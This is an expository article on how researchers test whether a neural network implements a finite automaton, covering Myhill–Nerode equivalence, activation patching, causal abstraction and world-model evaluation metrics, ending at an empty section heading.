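# Testing whether a neural network implements a given finite automaton

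## What does it mean to say that a network implements a finite automaton?

A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states, and its current state and the next symbol determine which state it enters next. Neural networks also process strings, and some trained networks give the same answers as a small automaton. Internally, such a network looks nothing like an automaton because it works with activations, the real numbers it computes between input and output, and there may be thousands of them. Those computations might carry out the automaton's procedure, or they might reach the same answers another way. Researchers try to tell the two cases apart mainly by copying activations from one run of the network into another and checking whether the later outputs change as they would if the network were following the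 automaton's procedure.

### The automaton and a running example

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, write a deterministic finite automaton as five items: an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ, which takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state. "Deterministic" means that there is only ever one next state. Applying δ again and again extends it to whole strings. If ε is the empty string and wσ is the string w followed by the symbol σ, then

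δ̂(q, ε) = q and δ̂(q, wσ) = δ(δ̂(q, w), σ).

The automaton accepts w if δ̂(q₀, w) is in F, and otherwise rejects it. The strings it accepts make up its language.

The mod-4 counter is a small finite automaton. Its alphabet is {a, b}, its state is the number of a's so far modulo 4, and it accepts when that number is 0.

| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | 0 | yes |
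| 1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | no |

On the string "abaaba", the counter starts in state 0 and passes through states 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 0. It correctly ends in an accepting state, since the string has four a's.

*An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic* (Straubing and Weil, 2010) points out that an automaton's current state contains everything it can use about its past. For example, the contexts (strings read so far) "a" and "baaaaa" contain one a and five a's, but both leave the counter in state 1, so the counter treats them alike whatever suffix follows. Conversely, the Myhill–Nerode criterion defines states by grouping contexts that no suffix can distinguish. Copying experiments rely on the fact that an automaton treats contexts alike once they reach the same state. If a network implements the counter, whatever stores state 1 after one context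 should be able to replace whatever stores it after the other.

### Two kinds of network

A recurrent network outwardly resembles an automaton. The only thing it carries from one step to the next is a state vector h, a list of real numbers, which it updates at each symbol σ by a fixed learned function, h′ = g(h, σ). A second function turns the vector into an output such as accept or reject. Weiss and colleagues remark that such a network is already a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) defines both kinds of machine as a set of states, a start state, a transition function and an output function. The machine is a finite automaton if it has finitely many states and a yes-or-no output, and a recurrent network if its states are vectors of real numbers. Asking whether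 a recurrent network implements a finite automaton therefore means asking how a very large state machine relates to a very small one.

A transformer computes activations at every layer and every position of the string, so it has no single vector of this sort. In the transformers that predict sequences, each position at each layer can read the activations at earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, so the network doesn't have to keep a running state. At the last symbol of "babba", it could use attention to read all five positions and count the a's afresh. If it does keep the counter's state somewhere, the tester has to guess the layer and position and then check the guess.

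### Outputs, decodable states and states in use

People who say that a network implements the mod-4 counter may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

In the weakest sense, a network implements a finite automaton if it accepts exactly the strings that the automaton accepts. Testing a finite set of strings cannot establish this. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to 100% accuracy on both training and test data for simple languages, but their method still found strings that some of these networks got wrong. Marzouk proves a limit for a related problem: for a class of recurrent networks that assign probabilities to strings, no algorithm can always decide whether the network agrees with a given probabilistic automaton.

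Matching outputs also don't establish that a network uses the automaton's mechanism. Suppose a network has one unit that holds the total number of a's, and an output stage that recognises the values 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 40. It agrees with the counter on every string with at most 43 a's, even though its internal state doesn't repeat every four a's. It gives the wrong answer at 44 a's because the output stage doesn't recognise that value.

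A stronger claim is that one can decode the automaton's state from the network's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the activations. If a probe can predict from the activations after each context whether the counter would be in state 0, 1, 2 or 3, then the activations contain that information. This doesn't show that the network uses it.

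Let the network have four units, x, y, u and v, with starting values 1, 0, 1, 0. On the symbol b nothing changes. On the symbol a, both pairs make a quarter turn: (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and (u, v) becomes (−v, u). The network accepts when x is greater than ½. Each pair then runs through the same four values:

| Counter state | (x, y) | (u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | accept |
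| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | reject |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | reject |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | reject |

A probe on (u, v) recovers the state without error on strings of any length. But the output depends on x, and x depends only on earlier values of x and y, so deleting u and v would not change any answer.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. The network computes i + j, k and i + j + k in three separate places, and its output is computed only from the full sum. It does not get that sum by first adding i and j and then adding k, although a researcher might well conclude that it does, because a probe finds i + j perfectly in the first place.

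The strongest of the three claims is that the network uses the stored state to produce its later outputs. The copying experiments address this sense of "implements". Probing can't establish it, because a probe only observes a run without altering it. Accurate outputs aren't enough either. A post from the Stanford AI Lab reports that networks can have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and still depart from the hypothesised procedure when researchers replace their activations.

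### One swap on the mod-4 counter

The basic experiment is called activation patching or interchange intervention. The tester runs the network on a base input and replaces some of its activations with activations from a source input. Suppose the base input is "babba", which splits into the context "babb" and the suffix "a", and the source context is "aaba". The counter is in state 1 after the base context, which has one a, and in state 3 after the source context, which has three. The tester also needs an alignment, which is a hypothesis about where the network stores the state. The experiment then goes as follows.

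1. Run the network on "aaba" and save the activations at the hypothesised location.
2. Run the network on "babb" and stop.
3. Overwrite the activations at that location with the saved ones, and leave the rest alone.
4. Feed in the suffix "a" and read the output.

Without the overwriting, the counter goes from state 1 to state 2 and rejects. If state 3 replaces state 1, the same suffix takes the counter to state 0 and it accepts. So if the alignment is right, the network's output should change from reject to accept, even though the base input still has only two a's.

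In the toy network, a single swap distinguishes the two candidate locations, which the probe could not do. Before the suffix, the base run has (0, 1) in both pairs and the source run has (0, −1). If the tester copies (x, y) from the source run into the base run, the final a turns (0, −1) into (1, 0), so x ends at 1 and the network accepts, as predicted. If the tester copies (u, v) instead, x and y are unaffected, so x ends at −1 and the network rejects.

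A swap in the state vector of a recurrent network gives new evidence about the mechanism only if it replaces part of the vector and leaves the rest in place. If the tester had copied all four units, nothing of the base context would remain, and the rest of the run would be identical to an ordinary run on "aabaa", because the state vector is all that a recurrent network carries forward. The result would be correct, but it would only repeat what a test of the outputs on "aabaa" had already shown.

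In a transformer, a swap at one layer and position nearly always replaces only part of the network's information about the input. Suppose the tester overwrites the activations at the fourth symbol in a middle layer. The final position can still read the original b, a, b, b from other activations, and if the network counts from those, it will still reject. That would be evidence against the hypothesis that the output depends on a state stored at that layer and position. The network might still store a state elsewhere or across several places.

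One successful swap does not prove much either. The suffix "a" leads to acceptance only from state 3, so the outcome cannot distinguish states 0, 1 and 2. Swapped-in activations might also make a network accept by accident. In their addition example, Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network to match the algorithm on every pair of inputs. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), copying the source activations from the place that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Testers cannot run every pair on a realistic network, so they have to sample.

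### From extracted automata to interventions

In the early 1990s, long before this experiment, researchers worked in the opposite direction, trying to extract an automaton from a trained recurrent network. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks on strings labelled by a randomly generated ten-state automaton. To extract an automaton, they divided the range of each unit into q equal parts, which cuts the space of state vectors into boxes. They treated each box that the network reached as a state, recorded which box each symbol led to, and merged redundant states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

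With q = 2, this recovered the original ten-state automaton from both a six-unit and a ten-unit network. Other values of q often gave different automata, most of them very large, and the researchers chose the small one that appeared repeatedly. The networks made mistakes, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings up to length 15, while the extracted automaton made none. The automaton is therefore useful to someone who wants to learn the language, but as a description of the network it is wrong on exactly the strings where the network errs.

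In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and that two vectors in the same box may not meet this condition. He gave an example of a recurrent network with three state units in which a thousand points, all starting within a ball of radius 0.01, had spread over the whole region the network's state could reach after fifty steps. With smaller boxes, the points would only take longer to separate. An automaton extracted from such a network would reflect the researcher's choice of boxes at least as much as the network. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, also note that recurrent networks trained on examples can end up with languages that no finite automaton can recognize.

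More than two decades later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested Kolen's worry experimentally in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars, a set of seven small benchmark languages, and grouped the state vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The initial values of the hidden units had very little influence on the extracted automata. This is reassuring about networks that have learned simple languages, but it does not answer the objection about what a state is, because Wang and colleagues kept only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol. This discards the cases in which the same symbol takes two vectors from one cluster to different clusters.

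Weiss and colleagues abandoned the fixed partition. Their algorithm checks how the network classifies chosen strings and adds a state to the automaton only when specific strings require it. The goal is an automaton that classifies strings as the network does, so the evidence concerns the network's outputs, although the search for counterexamples also uses its state vectors.

Interchange interventions were developed in research on language models in 2020 and 2021. The Stanford AI Lab post traces them to work by Geiger, Richardson and Potts in 2020, and describes a study by Vig and colleagues that year as an early and influential use of interventions to explain models. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues set out a general method, which is to state a causal model of the task, look for an alignment between it and the network, and test that alignment with swaps. They applied the method to networks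 that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, a widely used transformer, got 88% of a hard test set right, and the swaps indicated that it partly followed the hypothesised logical structure. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, got 46% right and showed no such structure. The causal model in that study was a tree of relations between phrases. For a finite automaton, the causal model is a chain of state variables, one for each symbol read, and each variable depends only on the previous one and on that symbol.

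## When do two contexts count as the same state?

Before copying activations from one run to another, a tester has to know which contexts ought to be interchangeable. The standard criterion is Myhill–Nerode equivalence, and it refers only to outputs. Two contexts u and v are equivalent for a language L if, for every suffix x,

ux is in L exactly when vx is in L.

The suffix can be empty, so equivalent contexts must get the same answer immediately and after every continuation. In the mod-4 counter's language, "a" and "baaaaa" are equivalent because a suffix with k more a's brings their totals to 1 + k and 5 + k, which are multiples of 4 for the same values of k. Kolen applied the same standard to state vectors when he objected to dividing a network's state space into boxes.

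### From classes of contexts to an automaton

If two contexts u and v are equivalent, they remain equivalent after the same symbol σ is appended to both. Reading a suffix x after uσ is the same as reading σx after u, and likewise for v. Since u and v already agree on σx, uσ and vσ agree on every x. A relation with this property is called a right congruence. Without it, the same symbol could take two contexts from one class into different classes, so there would be no transition rule. The clusters that Wang and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks had this problem.

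The classes can therefore serve as the states of an automaton. The start state is the class of the empty string, the symbol σ leads from the class of u to the class of uσ, and a class is accepting if its members are in L. No automaton for L can have fewer states. In any automaton for L, two contexts that reach the same state get the same answer after every suffix, so they are equivalent. Each class therefore needs at least one state of its own.

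It follows that a finite automaton can recognise L if and only if L has finitely many classes, and that the minimal automaton has one state per class. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Straubing and Weil credit this account of minimisation to Myhill and Nerode, who published it in the late 1950s. No finite automaton can recognise the language of strings with equally many a's and b's, because it has infinitely many classes. The contexts "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on all belong to different classes, since adding k b's to one of them gives a string in the language only if it has k a's.

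*On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (Bassino, David and Nicaud, 2009) explains that merging an automaton's equivalent states produces the smallest automaton for its language, which is unique except for the names of its states. Larger automata can accept the same language. For example, a mod-8 counter that accepts at 0 and 4 gives the same answers as the mod-4 counter, and a network might implement either.

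### How long the suffixes must be

States 1, 2 and 3 of the mod-4 counter all reject at once, so a tester needs suffixes to tell them apart.

| State | No suffix | Suffix "a" | Suffix "aa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | reject |
| 2 | reject | reject | accept |
| 3 | reject | accept | reject |

The suffix "a" separates state 3 from states 1 and 2. No single symbol separates state 1 from state 2, and "aa" is the only one of the four two-symbol suffixes that does.

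Take a complete automaton, meaning one where every state has a transition for every symbol, with n ≥ 2 states. If any suffix separates two of its states, then one of length at most n − 2 does. Call two states i-equivalent if no suffix of length i or less separates them. If some suffix separates two states, then i = 0 gives two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. Two states are (i + 1)-equivalent exactly when they are i-equivalent and each symbol takes them to states that are also i-equivalent. So once an increase in i leaves the groups unchanged, no further increase will change them. Every increase before that point adds at least one group, and there can't be more than n groups, so there are at most n − 2 such increases.

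The counter needs the full length. Its states split first into {0} and {1, 2, 3}, then into {0}, {3} and {1, 2}, and finally into four single states. Most automata need less length. Bassino and colleagues prove that for an automaton drawn uniformly at random, the average number of increases in length grows no faster than log n.

This bound applies to the automaton, not the network. The earlier network that stores the total number of a's recognises multiples of 4 only up to 40. After "a" and "aaaaa" it gives the same answers for every suffix with fewer than 39 a's. With 39, the totals are 40 and 44, so it accepts the first string and rejects the second. A tester who stopped at suffixes of length 2 because the counter has four states would miss this difference.

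### Testing outputs on pairs of contexts

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the criterion into a test for networks that predict the next symbol. Their automata define which sequences are valid. In the board game Othello, for instance, the symbols are moves, the state is the position on the board, and a suffix is valid if every move in it is legal. Vafa and colleagues counted a suffix as accepted if the network gave each of its symbols a probability above 0.01.

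Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether a network's top prediction was a valid next symbol. This test is weak because different states can allow the same next symbols, as states 1, 2 and 3 of the counter do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 keeps no record of the board. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, its predictions are still valid in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full.

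Their metrics look at longer suffixes. Let V(q) be the set of suffixes that are valid from state q, and let M(s) be the set that the network accepts after context s. Take two contexts s₁ and s₂ that lead to states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary consists of the suffixes that are in V(q₁) but not in V(q₂), and whose shorter beginnings are all in both. Replacing V(q₁) and V(q₂) with M(s₁) and M(s₂) gives the network's boundary. Then

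- precision is the share of the network's boundary that is in V(q₁) but not in V(q₂);
- recall is the share of the true boundary that is in M(s₁) but not in M(s₂).

*Compression precision* uses pairs of contexts that lead to the same state. No suffix should separate them, so a pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. *Distinction precision* and *distinction recall* are averages of the two ratios over pairs that lead to different states. Since nobody can list every suffix that a transformer accepts, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations per pair. A sample can miss a disagreement, so the compression scores are upper bounds.

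"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" applies the metrics to two Othello transformers from earlier work by Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. It also applies them to new transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. A perfect model would score 1 on every metric.

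| Transformer | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi rides, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi rides, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The older tests had shown little difference between the two Othello networks. Part of the championship network's low score may come from the 0.01 threshold, since it learned from strong players and the correct probability for a legal but bad move may well be lower than that. But the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the network also began to make illegal moves when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, 66% of its games stayed valid, and with a 10% chance, only 5% did. The synthetic network's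 share of valid games never fell below 97%.

The taxi results depend heavily on the length of the suffix. The random-walk network had perfect compression precision on suffixes of one symbol but only 0.50 on the full test. Its predictions therefore still depended on the route taken to reach the current intersection, even though a probe could recover that intersection from its activations 99% of the time.

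Vafa and colleagues tried a simplified version of the test on the large language models of the time, using seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was only 0.21 because it often judged a further statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. This figure is harder to interpret, because a model that gives inconsistent answers to the same prompt would also score low.

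In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how networks generalise when they learn something new. They repeatedly gave every state a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few labelled contexts, and looked at its predictions for other contexts. If the network generalises by state, contexts in the same state should always get the same prediction, and contexts in different states should often get different ones. A separate score measures each property, from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

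One task was a walk along a line of five positions, with symbols for left, right and stay. Every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time, but a transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different states. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, while the same architecture without that training scored 0.84.

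Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The networks tended to group states that have the same legal next symbols. On the five-position line, all three moves are legal from positions 2, 3 and 4, so separating 2 from 3 takes a longer suffix, such as two steps left. This grouping is coarser than the minimal automaton's division into states. These results are only indirect evidence about the computation a network was already performing, because they concern what it learns readily, and further training changes it.

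Others have since used the 2024 metrics to compare training methods. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training does not encourage a transformer to compress its past into a state, because it can use attention to look up earlier symbols. They trained transformers to predict their own next activations as well as the next symbol, and report better compression.

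In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied training a network to predict several future symbols at once, which makes it represent contexts that share a later symbol more similarly. Sharing a later symbol is a much weaker condition than agreeing on every suffix, and this training can produce errors. In a small linear model trained on the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened the transition A→D, which never occurs in the data.

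All these metrics rely on sampled pairs, so they can miss rare failures. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) instead search for failures in chess models by constructing valid move sequences meant to make the model predict an illegal move.

### When "close enough" does not give classes

The 0.01 threshold turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. A tester who wants to keep the probabilities could call two contexts equivalent if the network gives identical probabilities after both, no matter what suffix is added to both. Researchers define the states of random processes in a similar way. Trained networks will almost never give exactly identical probabilities, so it is natural to allow differences up to some tolerance t.

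*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) examines the problem with this relaxed relation. Two related contexts stay related after both are extended by the same symbol, but the relation is not transitive. Suppose that t is 0.15 and that three contexts give the next symbol "a" probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The middle context is within t of both others, but those two differ by 0.2. The tester can group the middle context with either of the others or keep all three separate, and the tolerance doesn't determine which to choose.

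The choice of which outputs to treat as equal can change the automaton. In an example with three states, grouping the outputs 0.5 and 0.6 reduces the automaton to two states. Grouping 0.5 with 0.4 still yields three, because the two states with those outputs lead on the next "a" to states whose outputs are not grouped. An earlier extraction algorithm by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a tolerance and formed its states by clustering, so its results could depend on arbitrary choices of this kind.

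There may be no finite grouping of contexts into states. Carrasco and colleagues describe a model over the single symbol "a" whose probability of continuing is always 0.4 or 0.6. A one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is off by only 0.1, which is within the tolerance of 0.15. But suppose the model gives 0.4 only at certain lengths, and the gaps between those lengths keep growing. For any two different contexts of those lengths, some suffix extends one to another of those lengths and the other to a length in between. The probabilities are then 0.4 and 0.6, and their difference of 0.2 exceeds the tolerance. Infinitely many contexts are therefore pairwise distinguishable, so a close numerical fit to an automaton doesn't show that the network's contexts fall into that automaton's states.

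One remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treat two outputs as the same if, for every symbol, their probabilities fall in the same interval. This relation is transitive, so it gives unique classes, and with seven intervals no two outputs in a class differ by more than 0.15 on any symbol. The drawback is that nearly equal probabilities can count as different, as 0.428 and 0.429 do because they fall on opposite sides of 3/7. The threshold of 0.01 has the same drawback. A network that gives a move a probability of 0.011 after one context and 0.009 after another fails the compression test for that pair, although the difference hardly matters.

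### Same outputs, different activations

If two contexts lead to the same state of an automaton but a network's outputs diverge after them, the outputs alone show that the automaton is not an exact description of the network. Matching outputs prove less, because two networks with identical outputs get the same scores on the 2024 metrics even if their mechanisms differ.

Contexts with the same future can also have quite different activations. Zhong and colleagues compared the activations of transformers on routes through random graphs, using a similarity measure on which identical activations would score 1 and the baseline was 0.01. For routes with the same goal and the same next position, the average similarity was 0.29 under ordinary training and 0.44 when the networks were trained on four future symbols at once. The networks got about 97% of routes right, so good performance did not require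 similar activations.

Whether such differences matter depends on how the network uses them. Suppose a network has the pair (x, y) from the earlier toy example and another unit, t, that counts the a's. The pair is (0, 1) after both "a" and "aaaaa", but t is 1 after the first and 5 after the second. If the output stage reads only the pair, copying t from one run to the other changes no later output. If it reads only t and recognises multiples of 4 up to 40, replacing the 1 with the 5 changes no output until 39 more a's have arrived. The network then rejects because t is 44, whereas without the replacement t would be 40 and the network would accept.

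These two designs give the same outputs on all strings with at most 43 a's, but a swap between contexts from different classes can distinguish them on a base input of only three symbols. The tester copies t from the run on "aa" into the run on "a", then continues that run with "aa". If the output stage reads the pair, the network is in state 3 and rejects. If it reads t, the total is 4 and the network accepts.

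## How does causal abstraction define a faithful implementation of a state machine?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. It treats both the automaton and the network as causal models and requires them to respond in the same way to corresponding interventions. Treating the automaton as a causal model defines what it would output if its state changed partway through a string, which a tester needs to know to score a swap. The five-part definition of an automaton does not cover such a change.

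### The automaton as a causal model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. To put an automaton into this form, one fixes a length T and gives every step of the run its own variables:

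- X₁, …, X_T are the symbols of the string, which serve as inputs.
- Q₀, …, Q_T are the states, with Q₀ = q₀ and Qₜ = δ(Qₜ₋₁, Xₜ).
- Y is the output, which is "accept" if Q_T is in F and "reject" otherwise.

This is the *unrolled* automaton. Each length has its own model, so the claim that a network implements an automaton covers a family of models.

A *hard intervention* replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Here is what happens in the mod-4 counter on "babba" if Q₄ is set to 3:

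| | Q₀ | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Q₄ | Q₅ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | reject |
| Q₄ set to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | accept |

The earlier states stay the same because they don't depend on Q₄. Q₅ changes because the same mechanism now computes it from the new value of Q₄. No string produces the second row in an ordinary run, since the counter never moves from state 1 to state 3 in one step.

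A neural network is also a causal model and unrolls in the same way. For a recurrent network, the variables are the symbols, the units of the state vector after each symbol, and the output. For a transformer, they include the activations at every layer and position.

### Translating activations into states

The network's model has far more variables than the automaton's. In the definition Geiger and colleagues use, an alignment gives each variable of the automaton its own group of network variables. The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none of them. For each group, the alignment also includes a function that maps the group's activations to values of the corresponding automaton variable. Together, these functions form a map τ from activations to states, symbols and outputs.

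In the earlier toy network with units x, y, u and v, the correct alignment assigns the pair (x, y) after t symbols to Qₜ and leaves (u, v) unassigned. Then τ maps (1, 0) to state 0, (0, 1) to state 1, (−1, 0) to state 2 and (0, −1) to state 3. In a trained network, τ would usually have to map many slightly different vectors to the same state.

The map τ also determines which interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the automaton. Overwriting the pair with (0, −1) after four symbols corresponds to setting Q₄ to 3. Overwriting x alone with 0 has no corresponding intervention on the automaton, because x is 0 in both state 1 and state 3.

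*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) derives the matching between interventions from τ, because an earlier definition that let researchers choose the matching freely could count causally different models as abstractions of each other. For example, suppose two models each have variables X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁, and in the second, the two are independent. The only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If "set X₁ to 1" is matched with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0, each model counts as an abstraction of the other, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first.

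The definition also requires τ to reach every value in the simpler model. Otherwise, one could add a fifth state with arbitrary transitions to the counter and still claim that the network implements the enlarged counter, even though no activations correspond to the new state.

### The commuting square

An automaton is a *constructive abstraction* of a network if two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate all its activations with τ. The second is to translate the input and the intervention, and then run the automaton. If i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the automaton, the condition is

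τ(network's run under i) = automaton's run under ω(i).

Diagrams of this condition show the two procedures as two routes around a square, and the square "commutes" if both routes end at the same place.

The earlier swap on the toy network meets this condition. When (x, y) is set to (0, −1) after "babb", the translated run has Q₄ = 3, Q₅ = 0 and "accept", as in the second row of the table.

If (u, v) is assigned to Qₜ instead, the translated states are again 3 and 0, but the network rejects, so the square fails at Y. Without an intervention, the square commutes for both alignments, because it then requires only that τ decode the right states and that the outputs match. These two requirements are the weaker senses of "implements", and interventions also require the network to use the state.

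The published definitions differ in how they treat unassigned activations. Under Beckers and Halpern's definition, overwriting only unassigned activations corresponds to doing nothing to the automaton, so it must not change any of the automaton's variables. This is reasonable for u and v, but too strict if the unassigned activations include a layer that carries the state to the output, because overwriting that layer can change the answer. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) avoids this problem by stating the condition only for interventions that overwrite whole assigned groups.

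Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version for approximate fits.

### What swaps can test

Nobody can try every possible setting of a network's activations. An interchange intervention uses activations from another run instead. Formally, the tester runs a model on a source input, records the values of some target variables, and then runs the model on the base input with a hard intervention that fixes the target variables at the recorded values. If the base input is b₁…b_T, the source input is s₁…s_T and the target is Qₜ, the automaton accepts exactly when

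δ̂(δ̂(q₀, s₁…sₜ), bₜ₊₁…b_T) is in F.

The tester makes the same swap in the network, using the group of activations assigned to Qₜ, and compares the network's output with the automaton's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two outputs match.

One practical advantage is that nobody has to write down τ for the internal activations, because the same two inputs specify the intervention in both models. τ is defined implicitly as the map from the network's activations on each input to the automaton's state on that input. If two inputs give the same activations in a group but different states in the automaton, no such map exists, and the proposed alignment is wrong.

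A tester can also take states from several source inputs at once, such as Q₂ from one and Q₄ from another. In the automaton, Q₄ then determines everything that follows, so the source for Q₂ should not affect the output.

Researchers can check every swap in a very small model. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their causal model has one intermediate variable for each pair. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 single-source swaps for each intermediate variable, and 531,441 swaps that fill the two variables from two sources. They report that the square commutes in every case.

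Even a complete set of swaps tests less than constructive abstraction requires, because swaps only use activations that the network produces on some input. Lorenz and Tull call the weaker condition that swaps test *interchange abstraction*. Activations for different groups may come from different inputs, but those within each group must come from a real run.

Constructive and interchange abstraction give different results in the toy network if τ assigns every nonzero pair (x, y) to the state whose own pair is nearest in direction. τ then maps (0.4, 0) to state 0. The automaton accepts in state 0, but the network rejects at (0.4, 0) because x is less than ½, so constructive abstraction fails. Interchange abstraction still holds, because ordinary runs produce only the four original pairs. If τ is undefined at (0.4, 0), as in the implicit definition, this point no longer makes constructive abstraction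 fail. The failure matters only if the claim covers the network's response to arbitrary disturbances as well as its behaviour on its inputs.

Testers usually weaken the condition further by comparing only the outputs. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, Erik points out that perfect accuracy on this test doesn't imply a valid causal abstraction, because the hypothesis can contain parts that the network lacks, as long as they never affect the output.

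For example, the mod-8 counter that accepts at 0 and 4 gives correct predictions for the toy network in every swap, because a number is 0 or 4 modulo 8 exactly when it is a multiple of 4. But the network has the same activations after "bbbb", which puts the counter in state 0, as after "aaaa", which puts it in state 4. The network therefore does not distinguish all eight states, so interchange abstraction fails.

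This failure cannot occur with a minimal automaton if the swaps cover all suffixes and always match the predictions. Suppose two source contexts leave identical activations in the group. Copying either context's activations into the same base run gives the same output after every suffix, so the automaton must predict the same outputs for both. The contexts are therefore Myhill–Nerode equivalent, and in a minimal automaton equivalent contexts share a state. In Geiger and colleagues' 2021 addition example, a single output was enough to distinguish two stored sums. An automaton's yes-or-no answer gives much less information, so the tester needs more suffixes.

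Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, sets a related standard. As Erik describes it, the method makes only swaps that leave the hypothesised values unchanged, such as swaps between contexts in the same state, and checks whether the network's average output stays the same. It also copies the network's components separately for each path from input to output, so that one run can mix more source inputs.

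### One step of a recurrent network

A recurrent network uses the same function g for every update, so the condition for strings of all lengths reduces to a condition on one step. Suppose that τ reads the automaton's state from the state vector in the same way after every symbol. The tester sets the vector to h, and the network then reads σ. Running the network first gives the vector g(h, σ), which translates to the state τ(g(h, σ)). Translating first gives the state τ(h), from which the automaton moves to δ(τ(h), σ). The square commutes only if these agree:

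τ(g(h, σ)) = δ(τ(h), σ).

A map with this property is a *homomorphism*, meaning that it preserves the transitions. The definition also requires that the network's starting vector translate to q₀ and that the network accept from h exactly when τ(h) is in F. Together, these three conditions ensure that the network and the automaton produce the same outputs. The translation is correct at the start of the run, an intervention on h sets the automaton to the corresponding state τ(h), and every later step keeps the two in agreement.

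The clusters that Wang and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks failed this condition whenever one symbol sent two vectors in the same cluster to different clusters.

Erik calls an abstraction "locally consistent" if it passes this kind of one-step check at every variable. If the check holds exactly for all possible values, the whole square commutes. If it holds only approximately, or only on sampled activations, the local and global tests can give different results.

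The condition allows a network to distinguish more states than the automaton has. The earlier network that keeps a running total n of the a's satisfies the transition rule with τ(n) = n mod 4, since adding 1 to n advances the counter by one state. By this definition, it implements the mod-4 counter on all strings of up to 43 symbols. The map may merge 1, 5, 9, … into one state because they lead to the same later counter states and, within that range, the same outputs.

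Often only a part c of the state vector is supposed to hold the automaton's state. The next value of c must then translate to δ(τ(c), σ) whatever the remainder r contains. The remainder may affect the exact activations in that next value, but not the state they represent.

Lorenz and Tull introduce a stronger notion, *mechanism-level abstraction*, in which each mechanism of the simple model has its own counterpart inside the network. The transition rule's counterpart must compute the next c from only the current c and the symbol. The toy network meets this requirement because each new (x, y) depends only on the previous (x, y) and the symbol. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions are mechanism-level.

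### Replacing all or part of a recurrent state

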